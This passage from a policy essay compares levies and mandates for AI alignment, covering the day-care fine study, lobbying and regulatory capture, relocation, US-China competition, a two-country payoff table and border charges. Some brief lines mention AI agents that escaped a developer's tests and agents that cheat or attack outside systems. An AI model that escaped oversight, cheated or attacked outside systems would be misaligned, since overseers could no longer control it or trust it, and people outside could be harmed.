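Faivre and Cen list another objection to levies, that a company may see the charge as the price of carrying on as before. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and when they came late a teacher had to wait.

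For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals roughly doubled at the six centers, with no such increase at the other four. The six centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but parents kept arriving late about as often as they had under the fine.

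Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the center would respond if they were often late, and a 10-shekel charge suggested that nothing worse would happen. The fine may also have led parents to see a teacher's waiting as a paid service rather than a favor they didn't want to abuse.

The first explanation also applies fairly well to companies. Executives learn from a small levy how little the government minds. They learn the same from a small fine for breaking a mandate, such as California's maximum of $1 million per violation, so this part of the objection applies to weak penalties of either kind.

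The second explanation carries over less directly, because a company doesn't feel guilty. Its employees may, though, and some can resign, sign open letters or join a competitor. Suppose leaving alignment out would save a company $30 million but cost it $32 million in resignations and bad press, so it aligns its system. The government then introduces a levy of $10 million on unaligned systems. If managers can now tell critics that the company pays for the harm it does, and this halves the cost of resignations and bad press to $16 million, leaving alignment out costs only $26 million, including the levy. The levy has then made things worse, because the company now gains $4 million by leaving alignment out.

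A levy backfires in this way only if it is smaller than the informal pressure it removes. In the example, a levy above $16 million would add more pressure than it removes. The day-care fine was tiny next to the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and a fine of several hundred shekels would presumably have made most parents arrive on time. The study is therefore a reason not to start with a token levy and raise it later, particularly since the parents' behavior didn't recover when the fine ended. It is weak evidence about large levies, and it covered parents at ten centers in one city, not companies.

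Some people would object to a levy even if it worked, because they think nobody should be able to buy the right to endanger others. Faivre and Cen accept a version of this objection for privacy loss and discrimination, which they say may be poor candidates for taxation. A mandate expresses disapproval more clearly than a levy, but its effect on behavior depends on the inspectors and the penalty.

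### Lobbying over rates and over standards

Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues call it a significant risk for AI, and it affects levies and mandates at different points.

With a levy, companies lobby over the rate and the exemptions. Outsiders can follow both fairly easily, because the rate is a single number and Congress's staff estimate how much revenue an exemption would cost. Lobbying sometimes succeeds anyway. Congress imposed a 2.3 percent tax on medical devices from 2013, suspended it three years later after heavy lobbying by manufacturers, and repealed it in 2019.

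Much of the lobbying over a mandate concerns technical details, such as which tests count and who carries them out. Few people outside the industry can judge those details, and a regulator short of experts may have to rely on the industry's own. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Lobbying that weakens a standard is harder to notice than lobbying that removes a tax, because the standard can stay in force for years and reassure the public while achieving little.

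A levy on revenue times misalignment would be open to both kinds of lobbying. If a change in the scoring method lowered *M* by 0.05, a company with revenue of $10 billion would save $500 million a year, so it could afford to spend heavily on arguing for the change.

David Sacks has a reasonable case for calling Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Anthropic was already ahead, it could afford the compliance staff, and the plan's waiting period before companies build on much stronger models would make it harder for others to overtake it. But the plan would also bind Anthropic more tightly than most companies, because the company with the strongest internal models has the most to lose from a delay in using them, and a power to block training would apply first to whoever trains the riskiest systems.

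The leaked bill that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a month earlier is a better example of the danger. Its critics thought it too weak, and a company can capture a regulator by keeping rules light as well as by making them heavy. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a rule would still make sense if a different company led the industry, and whether small developers could comply at a cost proportionate to their size, than to ask only who benefits from it.

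Companies also cite competition with China when they lobby. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology industry has invoked a race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, wrote in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk of AI. The argument may still be correct even though it serves the interests of those making it, so it should be answered on its merits.

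### Developers and governments abroad

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a country acts alone, companies may relocate to avoid its rules, and systems built elsewhere may still harm its people.

How easily a company can avoid a policy by moving depends on what the policy applies to. A levy on sales to American customers, or a ban on selling them untested models, applies to a developer wherever it is based. A levy on research compute, or a requirement to test models before internal use, applies only where the developer does that work, which it could move to another country. Unfortunately, the agents that escaped OpenAI's tests came from development, not sales, so the policies that would have covered them are the ones a company can most easily avoid by moving.

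Moving a frontier laboratory would still be hard, since data centers take years to build and researchers have homes and families. But the threat to move is somewhat credible. An article in Lawfare cites a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that over two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers had trained abroad, and many of them could presumably work in other countries.

#### Would China gain?

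Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think the usual regulatory tools are largely unavailable in the United States because people see them as holding back only American companies. They propose tax incentives instead. Their argument supports tax credits for safety research but not a levy, which costs American developers money just as a mandate does.

The think tank ITIF makes the competitive case most directly in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), which argues that Western companies are diverting engineers and capital into compliance while China's state-backed companies face no comparable burden at home. Part of the complaint is about the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, so it gives little indication of what safety rules in particular would cost.

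An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces serious AI regulation in China to 2021, beginning with recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes, and concludes that a country can regulate AI and still compete in it. But the most important Chinese rule, from 2023, mainly exists to keep generative models from producing content that breaks the country's censorship laws. Chinese developers have therefore caught up considerably under regulation, but that regulation hasn't imposed an alignment tax. Their experience is evidence against the claim that any regulation makes a country fall behind in AI, though it doesn't show that an expensive safety requirement would be harmless.

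Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments that believe in the race profess support for responsible AI while weakening their own rules to stay ahead and delaying or diluting international limits.

#### When a government gains by acting alone

Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab study this problem in an unpublished 2026 paper, *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, it shows how countries' strategic interactions shape their incentives to regulate.

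The game with two developers can illustrate such interactions. In this version, one developer is in country A and the other is in country B, and each government cares about its own developer's profit minus the harm to its own people. Each unaligned system still does 20 of harm. The table shows A's result and then B's for each case of where the harm falls.

| Who requires alignment | Harm falls equally on both countries | Harm stays in the developer's country |
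|---|---|---|
| Both | 45, 45 | 45, 45 |
| Only A | 25, 50 | 35, 40 |
| Neither | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

If the harm stays within the country, each government does better by requiring alignment, whatever the other does. If half of it crosses the border, the governments face the same dilemma as the companies. Each does better by 5 without a requirement, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 45.

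If a country requires alignment on its own, this costs its developer 15. The government gains if that developer's unaligned system would do more than 15 of harm to the country's own people, so in this example at least three-quarters of the harm must fall at home. The required share falls as the total harm rises. If each unaligned system did 200 of harm, a country would gain by acting alone even if only 8 percent of that harm fell at home.

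So a government that accepts the estimates has reason to restrain its own developers when the dangers are gravest, even if its rival does not. The example leaves out military power, which may matter more to both governments than customers do. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage will put the loss from falling behind far above 15. It also remains exposed to the rival's system even if it restrains its own developers.

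#### State projects and open models

A levy on a government laboratory moves money from one public account to another. A government can order its own laboratories to follow a safety standard, but it can't enforce one on another country's army.

Openly shared models are hard to tax or regulate because once anyone can download a model, there is no single seller to charge and no regulator can recall it. A country could still make cloud companies pay the levy on open models they host, or forbid them to host untested ones, but people running copies on their own machines would escape both. Requiring developers to test a model before publishing it is more useful here than charging for later use, although the requirement binds only developers within the country's reach.

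Strict rules may also push customers toward such models. After Washington cut off access to leading American models in June 2026, the article in Lawfare argued that every other government had learned that depending on American AI was a risk, and that the most available alternatives were open Chinese models. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, already build on Qwen, a Chinese open model. The argument applies more to sudden withdrawals than to levies, since customers can plan for a 10 percent price rise.

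### Border charges, matched levies and shared standards

A country can protect its own developers in its domestic market by charging foreign developers the same levy on what they sell there. The European Union does this for carbon. Importers of goods such as steel and cement must pay for the emissions from making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad.

A border charge on AI revenue or tokens would be fairly simple. A charge based on misalignment would require foreign developers to let testers examine their models. If one refused, the government could assume a high score. A foreign company with $2 billion of sales in the country would owe $600 million with a measured *M* of 0.3 and $1 billion with an assumed score of 0.5. Any company that expected to score below 0.5 would have a reason to accept testing, so a refusal would suggest that the true score was higher. The assumed score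 therefore has to be high. At 1, the charge would take all the company's local revenue, which comes close to barring untested models from the market.

A border charge doesn't help domestic developers compete for customers in other countries, and it may provoke retaliation. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that charged American AI companies for misalignment could expect similar treatment. The United States is much better placed to use such a charge because its market is large.

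Mandates can work at the border too. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. An article in ProMarket says that separate national rules can work well when compliance is cheap and economies of scale don't matter much. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, where a developer wants to sell one expensive model everywhere. The article suggests that as differences between countries' rules grow, companies may themselves start asking for common ones.

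Governments could instead agree to charge the same levy. In the two-country example with shared harm, an agreement raises each country's result from 30 to 45, but either country can then gain 5 by dropping out. A border charge that cost that country's developer more than 5 would remove the incentive to drop out, so the two policies work better together than separately.

A common levy rate is easy to write into a treaty, and each country can keep the money it raises. But a government could cheat by returning the money, for example by collecting $1 billion from its leading developer and then giving that developer $1 billion toward a new data center. If the levy depended on misalignment, a government could also score its own companies leniently. A common levy on electricity or revenue would be easier to check, but it wouldn't reward alignment.

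To set matching levies on misalignment, governments would first have to agree on how to measure it, which would give them most of what they need for a common safety standard. The prospects for an enforceable standard look poor. Chatham House considers such agreements politically untenable for now, because the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its companies itself, and China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. Chatham House thinks lasting cooperation may come only after a crisis.

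The two governments also compete over who writes the standards. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warn that a country whose standards prevail can strengthen its technological lead and give its companies an advantage in world markets. Each government will therefore be suspicious of the other's proposals, even sound ones. Common rules also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions long negotiations, less national control and fewer chances to learn from different approaches.

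Catastrophic risk may be the exception. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) says the major powers are beginning to agree on that narrow subject, though it calls the evidence scattered. The think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue between Washington and Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants national AI institutes to develop verification technology together.

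Countries could run some checks without access to a model's weights. Each could buy access to the other's commercial models and run the same tests on them, as private testing companies already do. The results would be enough to compare how often agents cheat or attack outside systems, and could support a border charge without a treaty. These tests would not cover models that companies and governments keep for themselves. To check those, inspectors would need the access that China refuses.
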